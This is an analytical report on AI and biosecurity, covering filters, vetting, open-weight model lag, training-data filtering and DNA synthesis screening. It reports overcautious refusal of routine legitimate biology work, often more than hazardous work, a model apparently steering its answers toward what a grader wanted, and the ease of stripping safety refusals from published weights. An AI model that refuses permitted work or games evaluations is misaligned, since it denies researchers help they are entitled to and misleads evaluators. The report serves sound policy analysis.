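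That leaves people like Constantinides and Quick, whose ordinary research touches on pathogens. They probably far outnumber vaccine developers, and a provider that blocks most biology questions would shut many of them out. Their needs are a good argument for narrower filters, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of the most capable models, since cheaper open-weight models answered the question well.

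### Far fewer trials of defenders

Researchers have run several randomised trials of whether models help people with tasks that an attacker might need to do, including one trial with 153 people in a laboratory. The mpox trial, which looked at defenders' work, had five reviewers. No randomised trial seems to have tested whether language models help a team detect an outbreak sooner, choose a better response or produce a working countermeasure.

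There is a lack of trials measuring how much language models help defenders, probably in part because AI companies' safety policies require them to look for dangerous abilities before they release a model, while nothing requires them to measure the benefits to defenders. Those benefits could still be large, but without trials, anyone who claims that defenders gain more than attackers, or less, is relying mostly on judgement.

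Trials of defenders should be easier to run than trials of attackers, because volunteers can do the real work openly instead of a harmless substitute. The mpox trial compared only 20 completed tasks. If its estimate of the time saved is right, about 60 tasks would have given it an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Those tasks would take roughly 30 hours of reading, preferably shared among more than five people.

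## Whether providers can tell defenders from attackers

A provider can give defenders more help than attackers only if it can tell them apart, and the text of a request often doesn't show who is asking. A laboratory making a live vaccine against a virus has to grow that virus, as would a weapons programme, and either might ask a model why its cultures keep dying. The provider therefore has to judge the person, the institution and the purpose as well as the text.

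Users' stated purposes aren't a reliable guide either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that a user who states a malicious aim is probably not very sophisticated. Some users may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If a provider had asked about their purpose, most of them would have given a sincere but wrong answer.

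### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic published that report on 10 September 2026. It covers many kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence from its own platform before. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific techniques.

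| Who used Claude | What for | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists with a project planned at a military research institute | A grant application for work that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked the requests |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Planning and analysing experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
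| An applicant from a state-linked disease laboratory | A complete grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity | Allowed it, since the project aimed to weaken a virus |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A library of venom components for new painkillers and other drugs, some of which could also paralyse | Allowed nearly all of it |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Allowed nearly all of it |

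The amount of help varied a lot. The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic thinks the weak models mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found but did not conclude that anyone intended harm. All five cases involved people using Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and in the last two Anthropic gave that as its reason for the bans. It could therefore act without deciding what the research was for. A provider could not rely on location if a scientist in Boston or Berlin asked the same questions.

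Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. It judged most to be ordinary civilian science and some to have notable dual-use potential, but didn't say how many were in the second group. The company takes all this as evidence that states of concern use its models for dual-use research, not that an attack is close.

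### The innocent explanation

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), thinks the cases could also be legitimate research. He points out that the pathogens involved already circulate and make people ill in parts of the world, so "studying them is not suspicious on its own". He adds that military involvement proves little, because the American armed forces also fund research on diseases that threaten their troops. He says nobody can tell from what Anthropic published what connection, if any, the work had to a state weapons programme.

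Scientists who get round Anthropic's regional ban may want secrecy, which Koblentz accepts can be a sign of a weapons programme, or they may want the best tool available. A second expert, whom Gounder doesn't name, likewise says that researchers may want the help their American and European colleagues already get. The ban itself creates some of this ambiguity, because where every user of Claude has to hide, hiding is very weak evidence of what a particular user is doing.

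The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and proteins vague in progress reports. This is harder to explain away than the other details, but it also has ordinary explanations, such as protecting unpublished results from rivals.

Koblentz's objection is convincing against the claim that Anthropic caught a weapons programme, but Anthropic doesn't make that claim. The objection doesn't show that the research was safe to assist, since legitimate work on making a virus more harmful can still cause an accident or produce knowledge that someone else misuses. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and making them public, but worried that all of this was voluntary. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports his view that the public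 needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

### Why an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people

Attackers are so rare that even a very good filter would mostly flag other people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a million people ask a model about biology in a month and ten of them are attackers. The filter flags 90 per cent of the attackers and, by mistake, 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so about one flagged user in 1,100 is an attacker.

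If *b* is the share of users who are attackers, *s* the share of attackers the filter flags and *f* the share of innocent users it flags, the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

*sb / (sb + f(1 − b))*

Catching more attackers hardly changes this result. A filter that flagged all ten would raise the chance that a flagged user is an attacker from 0.09 to 0.10 per cent. Flagging fewer innocent people would raise it much more, but for half of the flagged users to be attackers, the filter could flag only nine innocent people in the million.

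Nobody has shown that a filter can be that precise. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens AI agents' plans for writing genomes. In its test, the program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but with so few plans the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. To demonstrate an error rate of nine in a million, the program would have to accept roughly 330,000 legitimate plans without a mistake. The 288 plans also came from fixed templates, so they varied less than real scientists' requests do.

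Waiting for repeated flags doesn't solve the problem, because the filter's mistakes aren't random. If they were, only about one innocent user in the million would trip it three times in a row, compared with seven of the ten attackers. But a virologist asks about viruses every working day and would set off the filter every time, so the users with the most flags would include many of the defenders the provider most wants to help.

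### How vetting changes the numbers

Now suppose flagged users can apply for vetted access. Four-fifths of the innocent ones apply and pass, and so does one attacker with a convincing cover story. The last column of the table adds a stricter public filter, which flags all ten attackers but also 3 per cent of innocent users.

| | Filter alone | Filter and vetting | Stricter filter and vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
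| Innocent users flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Innocent users still blocked after vetting | 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Attackers blocked | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Attackers who get answers | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding vetting to the same filter gives 8,000 people the answers they need but lets one more attacker through. If the provider also tightens the filter, no more attackers get answers than with the original filter alone, and 4,000 fewer innocent people go without answers. The figures in the last column are optimistic, though, because a stricter filter would catch more students and curious members of the public, who are less likely to have an institution to vouch for them.

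The checks also take work. At half an hour each, 8,000 successful applications would keep about 25 people busy for a month.

A provider that vets users still has to decide what each group may ask. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to do this, using 542 test questions that fifteen experts wrote in three groups. Models should answer 144 of them for anyone, because they cover harmless biology or general facts about risky subjects. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and models should answer them only for verified scientists. The remaining 249 concern the narrow set of topics most relevant to a catastrophe, and models should refuse them even to most verified scientists. A provider that doesn't vet users has to either answer the dual-use questions for everyone or refuse them to everyone.

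### Legitimate requests that models refuse

Current filters have a higher error rate than the invented 1 per cent, at least for people whose work touches on pathogens. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that contained a hidden hazard. The agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks, but only between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones.

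Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. In the formula, *f* was larger than *s*, so a refusal would make it slightly less likely that the user was an attacker. The test was hard for the filters because its designers chose routine tasks full of alarming vocabulary and carefully concealed the hazards. Wintermute and colleagues also don't consider every refusal of a routine task a mistake, since developers may reasonably differ on how strict to be. But the routine tasks all came from work published in journals.

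Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters, which blocked tasks before the model had reasoned about them. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40 per cent of routine tasks and the model itself declined only another 4 per cent. Letting models reason about a request before anything blocks it might therefore reduce mistakes, but the evidence for this is thin because the filters left so few tasks for the models to reason about.

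Refusing more requests doesn't make a model better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stayed the same and only the target changed, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism. The 19 models they tested refused from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent of the same requests. They measured how well each model discriminated by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of dual-use requests it refused. Grok 4.20 did best, with a gap of 79 percentage points, though six models refused more overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than earlier versions at spotting dual-use requests, and its gap was 65 per cent smaller, mostly because it refused more harmless ones.

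Even the gap makes strict models look better than they are. One of the dual-use requests is for a protein that binds to a toxin, which could be the start of an antidote. A model scores higher for refusing this request, even though it may well come from a defender.

Wrong refusals do more harm when an agent does the work, because one refusal can end a long task. If each of 20 steps had a 2 per cent chance of a wrong refusal, about a third of legitimate projects would stop before the end. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six models refused every protein-design task they received.

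Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case from 2026 of a provider knowingly frustrating legitimate users. Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Constantin reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Most blocked questions went to the weaker Opus 5, which is much better than no answer, but the loss can still be large. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer Fable scored 52.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 29.0 per cent for Opus 5.

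The same announcement gives an idea of what unvetted biologists go without. Claude Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. One of the targets came from a dangerous virus, so the task is close to real countermeasure work. In September, though, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations.

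Proving that you are a scientist doesn't yet help much with access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company verifies the heads of academic and non-profit laboratories before giving them a special plan, but those working in biology and chemistry still get only Opus models. Anthropic could presumably extend this check, by adding some questions about security and purpose, to decide what they may ask.

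### Risky requests that models answer

OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards hinder some researchers, yet safeguards have also failed to slow beginners. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

That figure is striking, but the detailed results show that it counts participants who gave "no indication of difficulty", some of whom may never have encountered a safeguard. The models dated from mid-2025, and only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first Claude model with Anthropic's stricter biology protections. Companies also hadn't intended to block all the information the tasks required. The result is good evidence that safeguards in 2025 left a lot of dual-use biology open to beginners, but weaker evidence that beginners could get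 the narrower material the filters were built to block.

Developers have since diverged widely in how often their models refuse harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which any well-designed model should refuse. Eight of the 19 models refused them at least 95 per cent of the time, and three did so only about 1 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might deter an attacker better than a refusal, because the attacker would waste time on it instead of looking elsewhere. This is a bad idea because so few users are attackers. At the error rates in the example, a provider would mislead about 1,100 innocent people for every attacker, and some of those people would be vaccine researchers who acted on the answer.

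Anthropic's filter let the venom and toxin projects through by design, because the company had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. The users on these projects were trained scientists working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such areas, because it can't reliably determine a user's intent. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

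### Identity checks and the trusted insider

An identity check gives the provider information that a filter doesn't have. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Applicants can supply most of this, and a provider can verify it. But much of the evidence about national programmes is secret, so a company would need a government's help to use it.

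Even so, several of the people in Anthropic's five cases would probably have passed an ordinary check if they had lived elsewhere, because they were working scientists, some with state funding and credible institutions. Such a check confirms that someone is a virologist, which was not in doubt in these cases. It works best against impostors and isolated beginners, who can't point to a laboratory, a publication record or a colleague to vouch for them.

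Vetting also makes it easier to monitor users afterwards. In the example, the provider approved 8,000 innocent users and one attacker. If it then monitored them with a filter as accurate as the first one, it would get about 80 false alarms a month instead of 10,000. Reviewers who knew each person's project could investigate 80 cases properly.

Trusted insiders are the most likely to escape this monitoring. The 90 per cent detection rate depends on an attacker's requests looking different from other people's, but a vaccine scientist can ask many questions about a dangerous virus without departing from the approved project. Vetted access would even help someone like the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, because approved users get looser filters.

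For that reason, content filters are still useful after vetting. A provider can keep refusing the most dangerous requests from everyone, including approved users, as Marshall and colleagues propose. This limits how much the model adds to what an insider already knows, but it can't remove the insider's own expertise or access to a laboratory.

Employers may notice a change in an insider's behaviour that a provider would miss. Under a system that Anthropic is introducing for business customers, records of use stay in the customer's cloud storage, and by default the customer does any human review. A laboratory manager is well placed to ask why an epidemiologist has started planning virus experiments. But if the institution secretly works for a weapons programme, as Biopreparat's institutes did, the person reviewing the records may be the one who ordered the work.

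## Whether restrictions last when open-weight models catch up

Filters and identity checks work only on models hosted by their developers. If someone else publishes the weights of an equally good model a few months later, an attacker can switch to it, while defenders who depend on the hosted model must still pass the checks. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio warns that even the strongest protections on closed models "offer little practical security" if people can freely download capable models that rarely refuse.

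The usual reply is that a delay is valuable if defenders use it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for computer-security teams. In biology, vetted defenders could use the same months to build and test defences. Open-weight developers can also test their models before release or leave dangerous knowledge out of them.

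### How long the lag is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight release with the first public proprietary model that had scored as well on a general index. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the matching proprietary model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

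Other estimates of the lag in general ability range from about three months to eight or more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found a longer lag in the spring. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

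The choice of tests explains some of this spread. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, but CAISI included tests whose questions aren't public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them, so the shorter estimates probably understate the lag a little.

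It isn't clear whether the lag of open-weight models is shrinking. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October.

The practical lag may be longer for an attacker working alone. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to rent machines or use a copy that a company hosts. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

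### The lag in biology

SecureBio's warning uses a lag of about four months, which seems to come from the general Epoch AI index that Marshall and colleagues cite in the underlying paper. Nobody appears to have published a lag for the biology that matters most to biosecurity. SecureBio could now measure one well with its index of biological ability, which it calculates by Epoch AI's method, but it announced the index without comparing open and closed models.

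The nearest substitute tests give different results. DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly equalled Claude Opus 4.6, a model only about two months older, on two tests of science questions, scoring 74 per cent to Opus's 72 on one and 90 to 91 on the other. But it scored only 44 per cent to Opus's 60 on CAISI's private software test. So a model can be eight months behind overall but much closer in science. However, both science tests also cover physics and chemistry, and scores near 90 per cent leave little room for a better model to pull ahead.

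*Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biological data company LatchBio, suggests a longer lag in biology than the 95 days on Raschka's index. LatchBio tested Kimi K3 on drug development and the analysis of large biological datasets. K3's coding scores rivalled those of much newer models, but on nearly every biology test it performed at about the level of Opus 4.6, which puts it more than five months behind. LatchBio also noticed that K3 kept trying to work out what a "grader" wanted, even when there was no grader. This may make it less useful to scientists than its scores suggest.

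A general lag can therefore be wrong in either direction. It may be too short for biology because developers compete mainly on coding and some of them remove hazardous biology from the training data. It may be too long for judging what an attacker can use, because it compares models' capabilities without counting refusals. Public hosted models such as Claude Fable 5.2 block a lot of dual-use biology, so an older open-weight model that answers may already be more useful to an attacker than the newest hosted model.

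An average lag also doesn't show when open-weight models reach a particular level of danger. Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If Kimi K3 matches Opus 4.6, which came out nine months after Opus 4, open-weight models have probably passed the level at which Anthropic first applied those safeguards. This is an inference, because LatchBio didn't test weapons-related skills. If it is right, restricting hosted models of that level now does little to stop a determined attacker, and the case for restriction depends on the capabilities newer models add.

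### The 2023 warning about published weights

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models ...?* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger, Justen and colleagues claimed that publishing the weights of more capable future models would give many people enough knowledge to obtain a pandemic virus, however well the developer had protected the model. In their exercise, participants put questions to an ordinary open-weight model and to a copy without its safeguards. The ordinary model mostly refused, but the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for.

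Critics objected that no group had tried the same task with only the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which examines what open models add to existing risks. The student exercise that Sandbrink described also lacked such a comparison group.

The criticism is right about uplift, but the exercise did show that trained refusals can be removed once a model's weights are published. AISI still considers them easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. The forecast was also about future models. Zhang and colleagues have since run the comparison the exercise lacked for computer-based tasks and found a large effect, although their participants used closed models. The laboratory part of the forecast remains unsettled after the trial by Hong and colleagues.

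### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. The developer filters hazardous text out of the training data, trains the model on the rest, and releases the weights. This is a compromise between publishing a fully capable model and publishing nothing.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering dangerous material out of training data. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, removing text about biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject and no worse on unrelated tests. When the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, the filtered models were more than ten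 times as resistant to relearning as models with safeguards added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, so filtering offers weaker protection when the model is an agent that can look things up. This limit could also help defenders, since a vaccine laboratory could give a filtered model its own papers to work from. The models in the study were also small. Kimi K3 has over 400 times as many parameters, and a model of that size may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

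OpenAI's gpt-oss suggests that filtering training data can leave much of a model's skill in biology intact. The company removed hazardous biosecurity material from the data, yet the larger version did almost as well as OpenAI's best closed model at troubleshooting in biology. Troubleshooting draws on skills that every laboratory biologist uses, and a developer could hardly filter those out without making the model much less useful for science. Filters should work better on specific facts about dangerous pathogens.

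Results were similar for hacking in a much larger model. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The ability may have come back because much of hacking is ordinary programming used for a different purpose.

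Still, the cut had some effect on what anyone can download. Moonshot measured a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek at 85.7 per cent, and K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the filtering. One developer's restraint can keep the best open-weight models from becoming more capable, as long as no other developer releases a more capable one.

Filtering has worked less well in models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that retraining could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases, and that a model may contain useful traces of it even before retraining. One likely reason is that related organisms have similar sequences, so a model can learn something about the excluded organisms from those left in the training data.

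### What open-weight developers disclose

Outsiders can judge whether a developer has held back only if it publishes its tests. OpenAI has done this most fully. Before releasing gpt-oss, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, and it published the results. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions expert-designed tests of chemical and biological risk but gives no scores. DeepSeek appears to have published no tests of biological misuse. Moonshot published figures for hacking with K3.1 Pro but seems to have published none for biology.

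Governments have published little to fill this gap. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

SecureBio's refusal test is more informative. Among 52 models from ten developers, the most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. A user with the weights could remove those refusals, so a higher score would have given limited protection. But a developer that hasn't trained its model to refuse such questions has probably not done the harder work of filtering its data either.

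### Coding agents and biological tools

A strong open-weight language model, or a hosted one with poorly aimed filters, can also weaken restrictions on biological design tools. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a GovAI article from April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents are blurring Sandbrink's distinction between language models and biological design tools. Their new concern is that agents will help people alter design tools or build new ones, as well as run them.

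The developers of an open biological model had left one subject out of its training for safety. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, partly restored that subject in a single weekend with a coding agent, which never refused or asked what the work was for.

The experiment is better evidence that such work has become easy than that it is dangerous. The model clearly improved on material it had been trained on, but its improvement on new material could have been due to chance. Lukosiute knew machine learning well and could start from other researchers' published code. The team was willing to describe the result because better models for the same subject were already public.

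Developers can also quickly build a substitute for a restricted model from scratch. Google DeepMind limits who may download AlphaFold 3, but three graduate students at MIT took four months to make Boltz-1, an open-source model that Righetti and colleagues describe as equally accurate. If AI agents do more of the programming, building a substitute could require even fewer people.

Data may be a firmer limit than programming skill. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost $50,000 today. The protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to collect. An AI agent can write code, but it can't supply data from experiments that nobody has done. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary biological AI. Open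 design tools would then lag behind proprietary ones for longer than open chatbots do.

Righetti and colleagues want developers to vet users of the most powerful tools and to control access to new datasets on dangerous pathogens. They also want companies to test whether their coding agents will help modify biological tools, which most safety tests don't cover. If all of these measures failed, DNA synthesis screening would still be an obstacle for attackers.

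### When six months is worth the cost

A delay saves lives while it lasts if it prevents more deaths from attacks than it causes by holding up defenders. Suppose a restriction keeps attackers from a comparable model for *L* years. It also sets back some defences by *x* years, and those defences would save *S* lives a year. With *A₀* and *A₁* again standing for yearly attack deaths before and after wide access, the delay is worth its cost if

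*L(A₁ − A₀) > xS*

With Righetti's medians, *A₁ − A₀* is 12,000 deaths a year for models that cross both thresholds in the 2025 report. A six-month delay would then prevent 6,000 expected deaths if it eliminated all of the added risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the defences would save 20,000 lives a year. The delay would save lives on balance as long as it set the defences back by less than 3.6 months. With the approximate means, the difference is 50,000 deaths a year, so the delay would prevent 25,000 expected deaths and save lives on balance even if it set the defences back by the full six months.

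The lag affects *L*. If an open-weight model catches up after three months, a six-month restriction delays attackers by only three, and the acceptable setback falls from 3.6 months to 1.8. Defenders are still restricted for all six months. Exempting the defenders who do the most important work lowers *x*, and so does blocking only the narrow range of questions that matter to an attacker.

This calculation leaves out the defences that vetted users build during the delay. How much the delay helps them depends on how long each defence takes to build. In the table, all three building times are made up, and defenders start work on the day a new model appears. The other columns show how many months attackers have the model before the defence is ready.

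| Defence | Months to build | Months exposed with no lag | With a four-month lag | With an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for DNA screening software | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Early-warning system | 18 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Cleaner air in public buildings | 60 | 60 | 56 | 52 |

A four-month lag is enough to close the gap in screening software before attackers can exploit it, but it hardly helps with ventilation, which governments would have to start improving years before the dangerous model exists. Restricting a model for six months is easier to justify when vetted defenders have a list of quick repairs and people ready to make them than when the only plan is to wait for vaccines or building work that will take years either way.

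Hosting companies should also loosen the restriction on dual-use questions once a free model answers them equally well. At that point, blocking them mostly inconveniences people like Constantinides and Quick, who got a good answer from DeepSeek to a question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused. The companies could keep refusing the most dangerous requests, since some attackers won't bother to find and run another model. To know when to relax the rest of the restriction, they would need regular measurements of how well open-weight models do in biology, which SecureBio's index could provide.

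## Controls on models compared with controls on materials, and who sets them

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model gets advice, but still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. Governments and suppliers can control those things however many copies of the model exist. Most such controls also leave epidemiologists free to ask a chatbot about viruses. Restricting models may therefore not be the best intervention, though each alternative stops different attackers and has its own drawbacks.

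| Control | Attackers it hinders most | Attackers it mostly misses | Cost to defenders | Does it depend on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on hosted models | Beginners and people working alone | States, and anyone with a good enough open-weight model | Blocked answers for many people who work on disease | Entirely |
| DNA synthesis screening | Individuals and small groups that have to buy DNA | States, and insiders who already handle pathogens | Checks and some delays for laboratories that order DNA | No |
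| Customer checks by laboratories for hire | People with money but little laboratory skill | States, and anyone with their own laboratory | Paperwork, and having to reveal unpublished plans | No |
| Oversight of risky research | Insiders at supervised institutions | Amateurs and secret state programmes | Slower work on the most dangerous pathogens | No |
| Clean air and protective equipment | Anyone who releases an airborne pathogen, including a state | Attackers who use other routes, such as food | Mostly public money | No |

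Screening DNA orders doesn't burden most defenders, because nurses, epidemiologists and outbreak modellers rarely place them. Laboratories that do order DNA already give the supplier a name, an address and a means of payment, and the supplier can phone them if an order looks odd. A chatbot's filter has to allow or block a request within seconds, usually with much less information about the user.

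Limits on models have one advantage over the other controls, because the same model could help an attacker at several stages and restricting it can make every later obstacle more effective. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers face three independent obstacles and have a 40 per cent chance of passing each. About 6 per cent of them would pass all three. If a model raised each chance to 60 per cent, about 22 per cent would. Better access to models can therefore make physical controls less effective even if the controls themselves stay the same.

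### How DNA screening works

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it online from a company that makes DNA chemically. If the sequence resembles a known dangerous one, or the customer's identity or purpose is in doubt, the supplier asks for more information and can refuse the order. Some laboratories can make DNA themselves with benchtop synthesisers, so the manufacturers of these machines have to build the checks into them.

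Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had written screening software for suppliers. Suppliers have since had to update their software, such as with Microsoft's patch for AI-designed proteins.

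*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. It also wants attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This matters because, if 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine-tenths of those recognised a dangerous order, someone who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72 per cent of the time, but someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them and avoid being caught.

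Monrad and colleagues, who support screening, write that technical advances have already forced changes to their strategy, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

### A rule for federally funded science

In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders is now a condition of federal research money but not a general legal duty. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaced a weaker framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check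 their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply, so they can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy could also change under another president.

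Experts who welcome the policy have doubts about how well it will work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article relaying reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but isn't sure NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a heavy workload for biosafety officers at research institutions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

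Congress could extend screening to every supplier. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), the House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee after it was introduced on 31 August. California is also considering a bill, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that rules that differ by state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

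Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It's easy for AI companies to support rules on another industry's products. The manufacturers' support is more significant because they would have to do the screening, though a universal rule would also stop less careful rivals from undercutting them.

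The European Union and the United Kingdom don't appear to have binding screening rules yet. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law. The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, which suppliers follow voluntarily (listed in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). American rules may still influence European suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since a foreign company that wants American university customers will have to meet them.

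### Laboratories for hire, risky research and clean air

Contract research organisations run experiments for paying customers, and cloud laboratories let customers send instructions to automated equipment over the internet. Both are useful to small teams of defenders, but they could also weaken the barrier that hands-on skill poses to attackers, who could pay to have the laboratory work done for them.

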